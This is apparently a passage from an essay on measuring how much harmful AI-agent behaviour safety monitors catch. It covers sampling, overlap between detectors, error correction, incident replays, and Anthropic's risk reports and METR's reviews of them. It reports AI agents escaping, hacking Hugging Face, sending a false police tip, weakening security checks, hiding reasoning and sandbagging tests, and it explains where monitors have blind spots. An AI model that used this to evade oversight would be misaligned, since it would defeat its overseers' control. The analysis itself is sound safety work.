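The same weighting applies to OpenAI's random 5% sample of the traffic that its probes don't flag. Each harmful case in the sample stands for 20 that the probes missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 90 harmful cases that the probes flagged and 2 from the sample. The probes then missed about 40, so their catch rate is 90 / 130, or 69%. Because the sample contains only 2 confirmed cases, the 95% interval for the catch rate is wide, from about 38% to 95%. The calculation also assumes that the later layers recognise harmful cases equally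 well in both groups. If they are worse at recognising the kinds of harm that the probes miss, the probes' true catch rate is lower.

### Comparing independent detectors

A company can run a second detector over the same work and compare its finds with the first detector's, instead of paying people to read a random sample. Ecologists count fish this way, by tagging and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch has tags.

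Suppose that one detector finds 30 harmful trajectories, another finds 20, and 15 of these are the same. The first detector found 15 of the second's 20, or 75%. If it found 75% of all harmful trajectories too, the total is 30 / 0.75 = 40. In general,

estimated total = (cases found by the first × cases found by the second) / cases found by both.

Together the detectors found 35 different cases, so about 5 of the estimated 40 got past both. The second detector caught 20 of the estimated 40, a catch rate of 50%. The counts are small, and by a standard approximation the 95% interval for the total extends up to about 46 cases. Its lower end can't be below the 35 already found.

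The method needs confirmed cases, since false alarms would inflate the counts, and a way to tell when both detectors have found the same case. Its weak point is the assumption that finding a case with one detector doesn't change the chance of finding it with the other. Suppose there are another 60 harmful trajectories of a kind that neither detector catches, perhaps because the agent spread a flaw over many small changes. The first detector would still find 30 cases and the second 20, with 15 found by both, so the estimated total would still be 40. The true total would be 100, and the first detector's catch rate would be 30% rather than the estimated 75%.

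Two language models reading the same transcript are likely to share blind spots like this. It is better to pair a model with a detector that uses other evidence, such as network logs. But if each detector mostly catches cases the other misses, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high. With an overlap of 5 instead of 15, the estimated total would be 120. A third detector helps show whether two of the detectors overlap more than expected by chance, but it can't reveal harm that all three miss.

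Rare harm is a problem here too. In a year, the company in the running example has 120 harmful trajectories and catches about 17. If employees independently noticed 5% of the harm, they would report 6 cases, and on average fewer than one of these would be among the 17. If the two groups don't overlap, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

OpenAI made an informal version of this comparison when it said that its monitor flagged everything employees had independently reported. In the formula, the number of cases found by both equals the number of employee reports, so the estimated total equals the number of cases the monitor found, and the monitor appears to have missed nothing. The strength of this evidence depends first on the number of reports. If the monitor flagged five out of five, the lower bound on its catch rate is 55%, and if it flagged a hundred out of a hundred, the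 lower bound is 97%.

The bigger problem is that employees and the monitor tend to catch the same things, and more reports would not fix that. Both can easily spot an agent that announces it is working around a restriction, but they might miss one that quietly weakens a security check. OpenAI's result is therefore decent evidence that the monitor catches conspicuous misbehaviour, but weak evidence about other misbehaviour.

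A search of old records can also act as the second detector, but it may take a long time. Diario TI, citing The Hacker News, reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and that the company discovered it on 28 September. An August estimate of July's harm would have left it out. Companies should therefore revise their estimates as they discover more cases.

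### Correcting the flag rate for known errors

A fourth method uses only the share of trajectories the monitor flags and the error rates the laboratory measured. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

It starts from the earlier formula for the flag rate, here called a, with c for the catch rate, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate:

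a = cb + f(1 − b).

Multiplying out gives a = f + b(c − f). Subtracting f and dividing by c − f gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

b = (a − f) / (c − f).

The method estimates the base rate, b, and the company has to supply the catch rate. But the company can then calculate an end-to-end catch rate by dividing its confirmed catches by the total amount of harm, which is b times the number of trajectories. The method assumes that c and f are the same in production as in the laboratory.

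In the running example at the laboratory threshold, the monitor flags 1.0008% of trajectories. With c at 80% and f at exactly 1%, the formula correctly gives 10 harmful trajectories in a million. Small errors in f change the answer completely:

| False-positive rate used | Estimated harmful trajectories per million |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2,500 |
| 0.99% | 137 |
| 1% (the true rate) | 10 |
| 1.01% | −117 |
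| 1.2% | −2,500 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in the false alarm rate is enough to make the estimated harm negative. If the monitor is estimated to produce 10,100 false alarms per million and the company sees only 10,008 flags, the formula gives a negative number of harmful trajectories. Many analysts replace a negative estimate with zero, but a reader could take zero as a finding of no harm, when the data are also compatible with thousands of cases.

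A laboratory test with 100 false alarms in 10,000 harmless trajectories gives a confidence interval of 0.8% to 1.2%, so errors of this size are realistic. To estimate ten harmful trajectories in a million to within five, the laboratory would need over two billion harmless trajectories. Measuring f on real traffic doesn't help, because the company can't first remove the undetected harm from that traffic. If it treats all of the traffic as harmless, f equals a and the estimated harm is always zero.

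The correction is more useful for common misconduct. Suppose agents exaggerate their results in 1.9% of sessions and the monitor has the same error rates. The monitor flags 2.5% of sessions, and values of f between 0.8% and 1.2% give estimates of the exaggeration rate between about 1.7% and 2.1%. A company could reasonably use these estimates to track exaggeration from month to month, as long as its work and its monitor don't change much.

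### Replaying past incidents

A company that has had a serious incident can run its current monitors over the records and see whether and when they would have raised an alarm. This tests the monitors on harm an agent actually did, which no seed can fully match. The estimate is the share of past incidents the monitors catch, reported with the time from the first harmful step to the alert.

OpenAI did this with the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable model that the company used only for internal research. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. In the replay, described earlier, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach.

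If that is accurate, it is a large improvement. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the agents carried out much of the attack within 13 hours, so a warning of 30 hours could have made a real difference. But catching one incident out of one gives a 95% lower bound of only 5% on the catch rate.

Even this bound is too generous. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to the incident, so the designers knew what the new system had to catch, and the replay doesn't show how well it would catch incidents they hadn't seen. A fairer replay would freeze the monitors and their thresholds first, then test them on incidents the designers hadn't studied, such as ones from other companies. It would also report how many false alarms the same settings produce on ordinary work, since a monitor that flags everything would catch every incident.

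The incident's size, roughly 1,300 transcripts, also makes it easier to catch. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of flagging each of 500 harmful transcripts, it would flag at least one of them 99% of the time. A monitor could therefore catch an incident with hundreds of agents and still have a very low catch rate for a single agent working alone. The alert came after 30 minutes, when the agents had only begun, which suggests that this monitor's catch rate was higher, but one replay isn't enough to tell how much higher.

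A replay also assumes full coverage, because the company feeds the whole record to the monitors, whereas in July coverage failed. A replay also ends at the alert, so it doesn't measure how people respond. Metz and Stone report that an internal team noticed by 26 May that models were reaching the internet, more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Since the team had already seen part of the problem, an earlier alert might not have been enough.

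A company can replay only the incidents that somebody discovered. Suppose that only 20 of 100 harmful trajectories are discovered, and that the monitor catches all 20 in a replay but would catch only 10% of the other 80. The catch rate measured in the replay would be 100%, while the true rate would be 28%.

Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of OpenAI's replay, and METR and Redwood Research tested only the system from before the expansion. Detection of the real escape in September avoids the problem of hindsight, since a person began to investigate while the training run was still under way, according to Business Today. But this is only one success, and there is no count of the escapes that the monitors may have missed.

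### What Anthropic and METR conclude

Among developers, Anthropic has explained in the most detail how it judges risk from the evidence available. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), it rated the risk of high-stakes sabotage as "very low but not negligible". It argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, had no dangerous goals that it pursued consistently and was not good enough at deception to invalidate the tests. Internal monitoring, security controls and audits for dangerous goals provided further protection.

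The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low". It first argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models to misbehave, and its alignment tests.

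Anthropic then considers what would happen if a model were misaligned anyway. It judges catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is already known or appears only in particular contexts. It is less confident in its safeguards in the worst case, where hidden misalignment affects a model's behaviour across the board, and considers mitigation only "somewhat likely".

METR's review of this argument appeared on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to the safeguards. According to Diario TI, besides the reduced coverage, they pointed to simple ways to disable the monitoring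 and to human review that came days late.

Both sides therefore accept the same rating, but the reason for it matters because capabilities grow. Suppose an unmonitored model would have a 1% chance of carrying out catastrophic sabotage, and the company would catch 14% of such attempts in time. The risk is then 0.86%. Nearly all of the protection comes from the model's limited capabilities, and the company could switch off its monitors with little effect. If the model's successor would have a 50% chance when unmonitored, the same monitoring would leave a risk of 43%, whereas a 90% catch rate would reduce it to 5%.

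In February, Anthropic considered major harm very unlikely from models that couldn't reliably do complex technical work and had people closely involved. It considered such harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight, though the likelihood also depended on the models' goals and how closely the company monitored them.

An earlier test supports parts of both positions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that a METR researcher working inside Anthropic defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming. METR inferred that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. This favours Anthropic's monitoring, because a monitor has a good chance of seeing the plan when a model plans in writing. It also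 means that the monitoring works largely because models are limited in their ability to plan an attack without writing it down.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely heavily on reading their models' reasoning, and all three warn that this could become less useful. OpenAI says that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. To avoid making this worse, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged when something in training triggers a monitor, because a penalty could teach the model to hide its misconduct instead of stopping it. The policy is sensible, but a catch rate measured on a model that reasons openly may still not hold for the next model.

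Some replies narrow the disagreement. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes METR as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that risk is low. Anthropic had already conceded much of the point about capability. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's warning that models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe, which would reduce confidence that they can't exploit gaps in it. Anthropic also acknowledged that models might do worse on tests on purpose to get deployed or face less monitoring. If so, the evidence for limited capability would be weaker than it looks.

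METR's reading seems to fit the public evidence better. A system that samples some traffic at 0.2% and takes days to review a flag could have a low end-to-end catch rate even if its monitors do well in the laboratory. But METR has not measured that rate either. The weaknesses it lists show that harm could get through, not how much would, and a large seeded test might find that the monitoring works better than METR expects.

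Outsiders can learn only so much from the review because Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they made only minor changes in response to its feedback and changed no conclusions. They expect the terms of future reviews to be different because Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators.

Anthropic gave METR more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, which examined another part of the same report. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The review didn't measure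 the monitors, but an outside team with similar access could plant its own seeds and publish how many reached a reviewer in time.
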